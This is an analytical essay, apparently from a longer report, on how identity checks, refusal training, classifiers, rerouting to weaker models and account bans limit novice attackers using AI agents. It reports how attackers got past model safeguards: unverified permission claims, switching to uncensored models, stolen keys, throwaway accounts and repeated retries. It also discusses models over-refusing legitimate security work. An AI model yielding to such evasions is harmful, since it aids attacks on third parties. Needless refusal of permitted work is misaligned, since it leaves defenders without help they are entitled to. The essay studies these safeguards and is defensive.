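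Anthropic has no teen version and requires its users to be at least 18. Since April 2026, it has asked some of them for identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a request may appear when someone uses certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Users must show a physical, government-issued photo ID, not a photocopy or digital ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic has not specified which capabilities trigger a request, and that the company may ban an account for underage use.

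A teenager whom OpenAI identifies as a minor keeps a restricted account, while one whom Anthropic identifies can lose access altogether. Anthropic's policy therefore gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age or move to a service that doesn't check it.

### Errors among a million accounts

OpenAI's descriptions of age prediction give no error rates, although OpenAI acknowledges that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of a million accounts belong to minors, and that a system catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 2% of the adults. The system would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly flag 19,000 adults.

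| | Flagged as under 18 | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Adults | 19,000 | 931,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system wrongly flags only one adult in 50, but adults outnumber minors 19 to 1, so almost a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. A more cautious system might catch 95% of the minors but flag 10% of the adults. It would flag 47,500 minors and 95,000 adults, so two-thirds of the people under teen restrictions would be adults. OpenAI applies the restrictions when it is unsure of a user's age, which pushes its system in this direction.

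The benefit depends on how many of the people who misuse agents are minors. Suppose that one person in 1,000 tries to attack someone, at every age, and that this gives 50 attackers who are minors and 950 who are adults. The original system flags 40 of the minors, or 4% of all attackers. It also flags 19 of the adults, but they can have the restrictions lifted. If minors are instead ten times as likely as adults to try, 500 of the attackers are minors, and the system flags 400 of them, or about 28% of all attackers. Police believe that most booter users are minors, so 28% may be more realistic than 4% for simple attacks.

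Both figures depend on the uncertain assumptions that teenagers who mean harm are as easy to identify as other teenagers and that a teen account limits what they can do with an agent. A teenager can also borrow a parent's account. Once an adult has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account, so the system would not detect that someone younger had started using it.

### How OpenAI vets people for security work

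Identity checks have a more specific use in computer security, where attackers and defenders often make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to repair a program or from someone who wants to break into it. Refusing every such request would also block defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their standard safeguards for most users and relax them for those they have vetted.

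OpenAI's programme, which it now calls Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, and only organisations can apply for it. According to OpenAI, reduced refusals for some of the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, are available only under Red. An individual therefore cannot use the programme to get a less restricted version of the model that broke into AISI's hardest test network.

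An individual applies for Blue in six steps:

1. They sign in to a paid account and open the setup checklist.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security and register at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly.
3. They save their recovery keys and sign in again. Passwords and emailed codes no longer work.
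4. They prove their identity. Applicants must be at least 18.
5. They choose which physical key to use for Daybreak.
6. They check OpenAI's decision. Completing the other steps does not guarantee approval.

Even then, Codex keeps its standard safeguards until the person switches Daybreak on.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check and the physical key solve different problems. The identity check connects a real person to the account. The key then makes it harder for anyone else to sign in, because the secret that unlocks the account stays on the device. Someone who has stolen only the person's old password can't use it to sign in.

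OpenAI originally gave existing individual members until 1 September 2026 to get a key. Yubico (2026), which sells the keys, announced that day that the requirement had taken effect, but OpenAI's current help page gives the deadline as 1 October.

Organisations follow a different route, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes. They complete a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI decides which level it qualifies for. OpenAI's contract also makes most customers responsible for certain costs if anyone uses their access credentials in breach of its terms. This gives an employer a financial reason to control who can use the credentials.

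### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar process. Applicants sign in to a verification portal, apply as an individual or an organisation, and prove their identity. They then describe their security work, supply any evidence the tier requires, and accept the terms. Organisations must also confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days. After approval, access starts automatically on individual plans, but larger organisations must assign it to particular staff.

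| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | What Anthropic looks for | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software | Individuals and organisations | Verified identity and a description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | Evidence such as professional certificates, past reports or accreditation | Up to 75 |
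| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, reviewed in depth with the US government | Up to 25 |

A beginner would struggle to supply the evidence for Red Team Access. Defense Access requires much less, and Anthropic explicitly includes among those eligible independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, some of whom may be novices.

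Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, so approval doesn't help someone who wants an agent to replace a booter. The company also normally keeps members' data so that it can look for misuse. An initial check would not reveal whether an approved person later changes their mind, loses their job or lets somebody else use the account.

### Researchers whom the checks turned away

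In August 2026, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting an error in its verification process. The company apologised and asked them to reapply. In the OpenAI forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had been a member for more than a month reapplied and was told that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval. According to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost access.

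In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reports that OpenAI turned down their application even though they had passed Persona's identity check and already joined Anthropic's programme. A colleague on the same team got through after trying several devices. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* comes from a user who had been a member since April but whose work account could not use Advanced Account Security. Support suggested a personal account, which OpenAI then refused. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in Saudi Arabia reports about ten failed attempts with an ID card and passport.

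These complaints don't show how often OpenAI rejects legitimate researchers. People who pass quickly have little reason to write about it, and the threads mostly contain one side of the story. OpenAI considers more than identity, so a refusal after a successful Persona check is not necessarily a mistake.

Rejected applicants have trouble correcting whatever went wrong. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. An older version of its guidance ruled out retries and appeals, while the current one allows another attempt if the verification process offers it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, acknowledged that the company expected to reject some eligible people by mistake and provided an appeal form.

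Vague refusals may be useful for security, since an impostor could learn what to change from a detailed explanation. But a provider could let a second person review a refusal without telling the applicant which signal caused it.

### How checks could reduce misuse

Age and identity checks could reduce misuse by deterring people, making it harder for banned users to return, and helping police identify offenders. Forrester expects them to deter misuse and make users easier to track, but offers no data.

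Identity checks deter only people who think they are doing something risky. A teenager who believes that flooding a website with traffic is legal, as many booter customers did, has little reason to worry about giving a real name. Someone who knows it is a crime may hesitate, or may look for an agent that doesn't check identity.

An identity document makes it easier to recognise someone who returns under a new email address. In the earlier example of 10,000 attempted attacks, people tried again after 5,000 blocked attempts, and 500 of the second attempts succeeded. If an identity check turned away four in five of these second attempts, only 1,000 would reach the provider's other safeguards, which would stop half. With a 20% success rate, the remaining 500 would add 100 successful attacks instead of 500. The check works only if the provider applies it to new accounts before they can do harm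 and keeps enough information to recognise a match.

Identity checks probably help police less with paid accounts, which usually leave a payment record anyway. Booter customers also seldom hid their internet addresses. A verified name would help most when the account is free or the payment is hard to trace, but it can point to the wrong person if the attacker is using a copied agent, as in the OALABS case.

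A physical key protects sign-in, so it may not help if a thief copies an agent that has already signed in. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring members of its programme to replace API keys at least every seven days. A stolen key then stops working within a week, unless the thief can steal the new one too. Defense Access will ban long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. These rules do not protect accounts outside the programme.

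Open-weight models are a larger gap. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it expected capable models from many providers, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon. People can run a downloaded model without showing ID. Forrester also expects some users to respond to identity checks by switching providers or running their own models. Attackers with enough skill to set up a model are the most likely to run their own, although setup is getting easier.

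In its application form for organisations, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI says it does not expect its extra checks to prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk of harm significantly when combined with its other safeguards. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's description of its programme compares misuse by agents before and after the checks began.

The closest evidence from booters is that most vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal did not switch to Bitcoin when they could no longer use PayPal. An identity check might discourage casual misuse of agents in a similar way. However, agents have many lawful uses, so people have more reason to complete a check than booter customers had for learning to use Bitcoin.

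Providers could measure how document checks affect the number of attacks by introducing the checks at different times for randomly chosen groups of new accounts. They would compare how many people in each group started an attack, and would include people who abandoned the check in the comparison. They would also need outside reports of attacks to count people who had moved to another model.

### What honest users give up

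In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a customer service contractor and may have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review users' appeals of age decisions.

An error by an age prediction system creates the same kind of risk. In the example of a million accounts, 19,000 adults would have to send a selfie or an ID to regain full access. The number of images a thief could steal depends on how long the verification company keeps them. OpenAI says that Persona deletes them within seven days. If the 19,000 adults verified evenly over a year, about 52 would do so each day, and Persona would hold images from roughly 360 of them at any time. If the company kept every image for the whole year, a single theft at the end could expose all 19,000 adults. Deleting images quickly helps less against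 an intruder who stays in the system for months and copies each new one.

OpenAI receives the person's date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, but not the ID or selfie. Anthropic can view the images through Persona, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. According to its help page, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, but the page does not state how long that is.

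Age prediction avoids collecting documents from most people, but it requires continually analyzing what they discuss and when they are online. OpenAI lets users who object to this verify their age instead, if their account has that option.

A verified name also makes any later leak of the account more damaging. According to OpenAI's page on Advanced Account Security, a ChatGPT account can hold sensitive personal and professional information and connect to other tools. Linking that information to a legal name could endanger a journalist or political dissident. Some customers object on principle. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a complaint about having to hand over a government ID to use advanced models and then losing access anyway.

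Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Someone may lack an accepted ID or be unable to afford a paid plan. Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic says it considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. It also says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

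These restrictions may be reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities, but they affect defenders as well as attackers. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argues that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. A volunteer who maintains widely used software in an unsupported country cannot get access to a model that refuses fewer requests, which helps approved companies check their code, while an attacker in the same country can download an open-weight model without approval.

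## Refusals, monitoring and bans: what stops a novice attacker

Identity checks limit who can use an agent's hacking abilities. A novice who gets past them, or uses an agent without them, still needs the model to do the work. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, use classifiers to catch what the training misses, send suspicious requests to a weaker model, and suspend or close accounts. They also share information with police and other companies. In logs attackers left behind, the safeguards on older models seldom stopped anyone for long. The stricter safeguards Anthropic introduced in June 2026 have done well in expert tests, but they also block more legitimate work.

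### Refusal training and classifiers

In refusal training, the developer trains a model before release to decline certain requests, so the refusal comes from the same model that would do the work. OpenAI says it trained one of its coding models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login details. Many requests are less clear because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

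Classifiers add a separate check. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they examine an interaction as it happens and block the response if the request or the output looks dangerous. Fable 5 is the public version of a very capable Anthropic model. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners.

Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that attackers and defenders both have a use for the activity.

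| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, other malicious software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated break-ins, guessing passwords, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
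| Benign | Repairing known weaknesses, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A teenager's request to flood a school's website falls into the first category. These classifiers don't cover scams or cheating in games, although Anthropic has separate ones for some excluded topics.

Anthropic blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then unlocks only requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. A wider margin gives more protection but causes more false alarms. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

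The checks can also react to something the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two later models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. An honest user could therefore trigger a check by asking for a summary of a security article.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

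When the classifiers block a security request to Fable 5, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, Anthropic's apps by default send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog, reports that OpenAI's Codex similarly sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2. OpenAI now also shows a message offering to retry with a model that may be less capable.

Rerouting a request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, because an honest user still gets an answer. It also withholds the newest model's best abilities from an attacker. But the weaker model may still be good enough for a simple attack. The attacker in the OALABS case broke into companies with Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.8, and to a lesser extent with GPT-5.2-Codex, a close relative of GPT-5.2. RAND's agent, using models from the 4.6 generation, solved every challenge.

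When a novice attacks a poorly defended target, most of the protection therefore has to come from the weaker model's safeguards. Opus 4.8 has some safeguards and can block the request a second time.

### Suspensions, bans and shared intelligence

One flag is weak evidence that somebody is an attacker. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they trigger in exactly 5% of sessions, and one session in 1,000 is malicious. Even if the safeguards catch every malicious session, 98% of flagged sessions would be harmless.

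Providers therefore look for repeated flags before they restrict an account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the company can suspend an API customer's access to the model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a business labels each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one user's behaviour can cut off the whole organisation. The suspension lasts seven days unless OpenAI's support staff lift it sooner. In Codex, repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model.

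Bans can be useful even if the person comes back, because the provider learns from the account. Guru and colleagues used their study of 832 banned accounts to update Anthropic's classifiers. But the number of bans is a poor measure of how well the system works, since nobody knows how many attackers it missed.

Stolen access makes bans less effective. Anthropic describes fraudulent resellers of stolen API keys who keep adding new keys and use each one until its allowance runs out. In one case, an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account in such a case cuts off an innocent customer.

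A ban also applies only to one company's service, but sharing information can help others recognise the same attacker. After Anthropic banned suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, it contacted authorities, other companies and the victims. Providers also receive information from outside, as when a tip from independent investigators led Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

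OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks, including scams and state-backed operations, that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. Providers probably investigate organised groups in this way much more often than a teenager working alone, whom they are more likely to handle automatically.

### What the refusal records show

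In RAND's trial of chatbots, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient. The trial had no group with an unrestricted model, so it did not measure how much less efficient. Its estimates of uplift include the effect of the safeguards, and the same models might have helped more without them.

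The OALABS logs contain far fewer interventions. In more than 1,000 sessions, the attacker ran into nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex. Most came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, according to Help Net Security, so they were too late to prevent the theft. He eventually got suggestions anyway. Claude's safeguards also blocked the OALABS researchers several times while they were building a program to analyse his logs.

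The RAND and OALABS results differ less than they seem to, because RAND counted people and OALABS counted sessions. If each session had a 1% chance of being blocked, a person who ran 69 sessions would have about a 50% chance of being blocked at least once. The tasks and models also differed, so neither figure gives a general refusal rate.

Cisco Talos concluded from its collection of logs that guardrails gave little protection, though it did not calculate a rate. In both the Talos and OALABS records, models often accepted unverified claims that the user had permission. Their refusals were also inconsistent. One operator got a refusal when he asked to run an exploit against a live website, but got help with password attacks in other conversations.

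Refusals seem to have hindered beginners more than skilled attackers. The models often asked a novice bug hunter for proof of authorisation. Talos found that the files of Hephaestus, the sophisticated attack framework, contained little or no sign of a model objecting. This pattern comes from only a few cases and may not hold generally.

The timing of a refusal also matters. The novice building denial-of-service software met no serious resistance until the model had produced a basic working version. Blocking the first request would have been much better for the potential victims. The late resistance still hindered the novice, who could not fix faults without the model, whereas an expert could have finished the program alone.

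### Repeated attempts and new accounts

A safeguard that blocks most requests can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier blocks each harmful request with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 requests gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Now suppose the provider closes the account after the third blocked request. The novice gets a request through unless the first three all fail, so the chance of success falls to 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. Each new account allows another three attempts.

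| Accounts, each closed at the third block | Chance that at least one request gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 7 | 89% |

Seven accounts are enough to cancel the benefit of the closures. A ban is therefore much more useful if the provider can recognise someone who returns. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes a Russian-speaking group that used temporary email accounts for one-off sessions. A rule that counts blocks on each account would seldom catch such a group.

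Account limits are more effective when an attack requires several harmful requests. If a novice needs five requests to get through, the chance of reaching five on one account before the third block is less than one in 5,000. Without a limit, the novice would need about 50 attempts on average, which is tedious but possible in a day.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and they usually aren't. At one extreme, a tenth of novices might have a request that always gets through and the rest one that never does. The share who succeed would then stay at 10% even if everyone tried 20 times. At the other extreme, a novice who finds a jailbreak might get every later request through.

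Closing accounts after a set number of blocks also does little if the classifier is rarely triggered. The attacker in the OALABS case was blocked in about 1% of his sessions, so a ban at the third block would have allowed him about 300 sessions on average. Most of the blocks concerned making money, so the third might have come after many of the break-ins.

A stricter rule, such as banning an account after three blocked requests in a year, would also shut out honest users. Suppose a security analyst makes 1,000 legitimate requests a year and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them. The analyst would almost certainly be banned within the year. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, about 8% of such analysts would lose their accounts. Temporary suspensions and human review make these mistakes less harmful, but they also give an attacker more time.

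### No known hacking with Anthropic's best-guarded models

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its hacking cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. The one misuse case involving those models was distillation, the use of a model's answers to train another model.

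This is encouraging, but strong safeguards may not be the explanation, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about a quarter of the nine months. Anthropic released it on 9 June, then suspended it on 12 June after the US government banned access by foreign nationals, whom the company could not reliably identify. It returned on 1 July.

Price may also have put people off. From 8 July, subscribers on most plans had to pay extra to use Fable 5. The extra charge would matter to a teenager, but not to someone using a stolen key.

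Only selected organisations had access to Mythos 5, which may explain the lack of known misuse. Many attackers also had no need for a stronger model, because older ones already did what they wanted.

Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, so some may have gone unnoticed. Rerouting could also affect the result. If an attacker asks Fable 5 for an exploit and Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, the resulting misuse might appear in the records as an Opus case.

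Anthropic describes a group of Russian-speaking criminals who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude and failed each time. Lack of interest therefore can't be the only reason attackers don't use the strongest models. But these attackers were experienced, so the case provides little evidence about what novices want.

There is no good comparison with OpenAI, because its June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two propaganda campaigns and no hacking. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for one of the campaigns, but helped with much of that campaign's other work.

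Providers could settle more of this by publishing the number of confirmed misuse cases per million requests for each model over the same period. They would need to record which model the attacker originally chose, so that requests rerouted to a weaker model do not count against it.

### Expert tests, and what they leave out

Staged attacks test safeguards more directly. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. By mid-June, none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

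Amazon researchers found a narrower way round the safeguards, and their report led to the government's ban. Anthropic says the method exposed only abilities that less capable models also had. It trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this method, not to all attacks on Fable 5. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered both extraordinarily strong.

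The testers were experts. A novice working alone would probably do worse, but could use a jailbreak that an expert has published. A useful test would give novices the jailbreaks published in the previous month and measure how many harmful tasks they completed before the provider suspended their accounts.

A draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, may also understate the danger from novices. One part of the score measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including whether it helps experts "and not only novices". The scale rates any jailbreak that scores zero on this part as merely informational, however easy it is to use.

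This makes sense for finding the most dangerous new abilities. But a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners carry out a familiar attack could score zero, because tools for the attack already exist. The jailbreak would still increase two terms in the formula for expected harm: the number of operators and their chance of success. The scale does let reviewers raise a score they think underestimates the risk.

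### What stricter blocking costs defenders

OALABS's researchers oppose broader refusals, arguing that they would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or less restricted models. One of the researchers doubts that even people can reliably tell an authorised simulated attack from a real one.

There is good evidence that the safeguards also hinder defenders. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". Another security specialist found that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it added after Amazon's report flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

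The rate is probably much higher among security staff than the average of less than 5% of sessions, because most other users seldom ask about exploits. Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that false alarms are relatively common in cybersecurity. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but only in the categories with the fewest false alarms, which do not include cybersecurity.

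Rerouting and vetted access reduce the burden on defenders but do not remove it. A company waiting for approval has to use a weaker model to look for vulnerabilities in its own software. If an attacker finds one first, the safeguard has contributed to the harm it was meant to prevent. Neither the providers nor their critics have published an estimate of how often this happens.

### Would a novice switch as easily as an expert?

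The other half of the objection is that blocked attackers will move to open-weight models. Talos documented a similar case, in which a Spanish-speaking attacker built an agent on OpenClaw to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. The first model refused, and the attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals. That model did the work quickly. At least once, the agent went on to copy a database with more than 1,300 users.

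This attacker was not a typical novice. They had given the agent a memory, a method and standing instructions, and had set up a second bot to coordinate the work. The novice with the denial-of-service software kept arguing with the same model instead of switching to another. Both cases fit a pattern in which novices switch models less readily, but two cases are too few to establish it.

Switching to a less restricted model is probably harder for a novice than for an expert. Anyone who switches has to know that such a model exists, judge whether it is good enough, and connect it to an agent. Running it locally also requires a suitable computer. An expert can correct a weaker model's mistakes, but a novice depends on the model for nearly everything. Even the best agent in the capture-the-flag study did far worse with a weaker model.

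A novice looking for an alternative may also become a victim. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but gave customers a different model, along with software that stole their login details.

These obstacles are shrinking as agents become easier to set up. Someone could also sell access to an unrestricted model, much as booters sell denial-of-service attacks, although police could then arrest the supplier.

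Attackers' current habits are a poor guide to how they would respond to stricter safeguards. Axios reports that hackers of all skill levels in Talos's study mostly used closed models, which run only on their providers' systems. But Talos drew on logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so its sample is skewed towards closed models. Those models also usually complied, so their users had little reason to switch.

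The propaganda campaigns in OpenAI's June report also used American models, even though Chinese open-weight models were available, and OpenAI could not determine why. However, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the attackers OpenAI banned were increasingly using several models. These attackers may need only a few minutes to switch models after a refusal.

The effect of stricter blocking depends on how many people switch to another model and how good that model is. The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose 1,000 novices and 100 experts each attempt one attack with a hosted agent, and 20% of the novices and 60% of the experts succeed. The provider then blocks all of them. In every case below, 80% of the experts switch to an open-weight model. If that model is weaker, 10% of the novices and 50% of the experts who switch succeed.

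| | Novices' successes | Experts' successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blocking | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| 20% of novices switch, to a weaker model | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% of novices switch, to a weaker model | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 80% of novices switch, to an equally good model | 160 | 48 | 208 |

If the open-weight model is clearly worse, stricter blocking prevents more than half of the successful attacks, even if novices switch to that model as readily as experts do. If the open-weight model is just as good, blocking prevents only a fifth of them. Defenders face the same number of false alarms in both cases.
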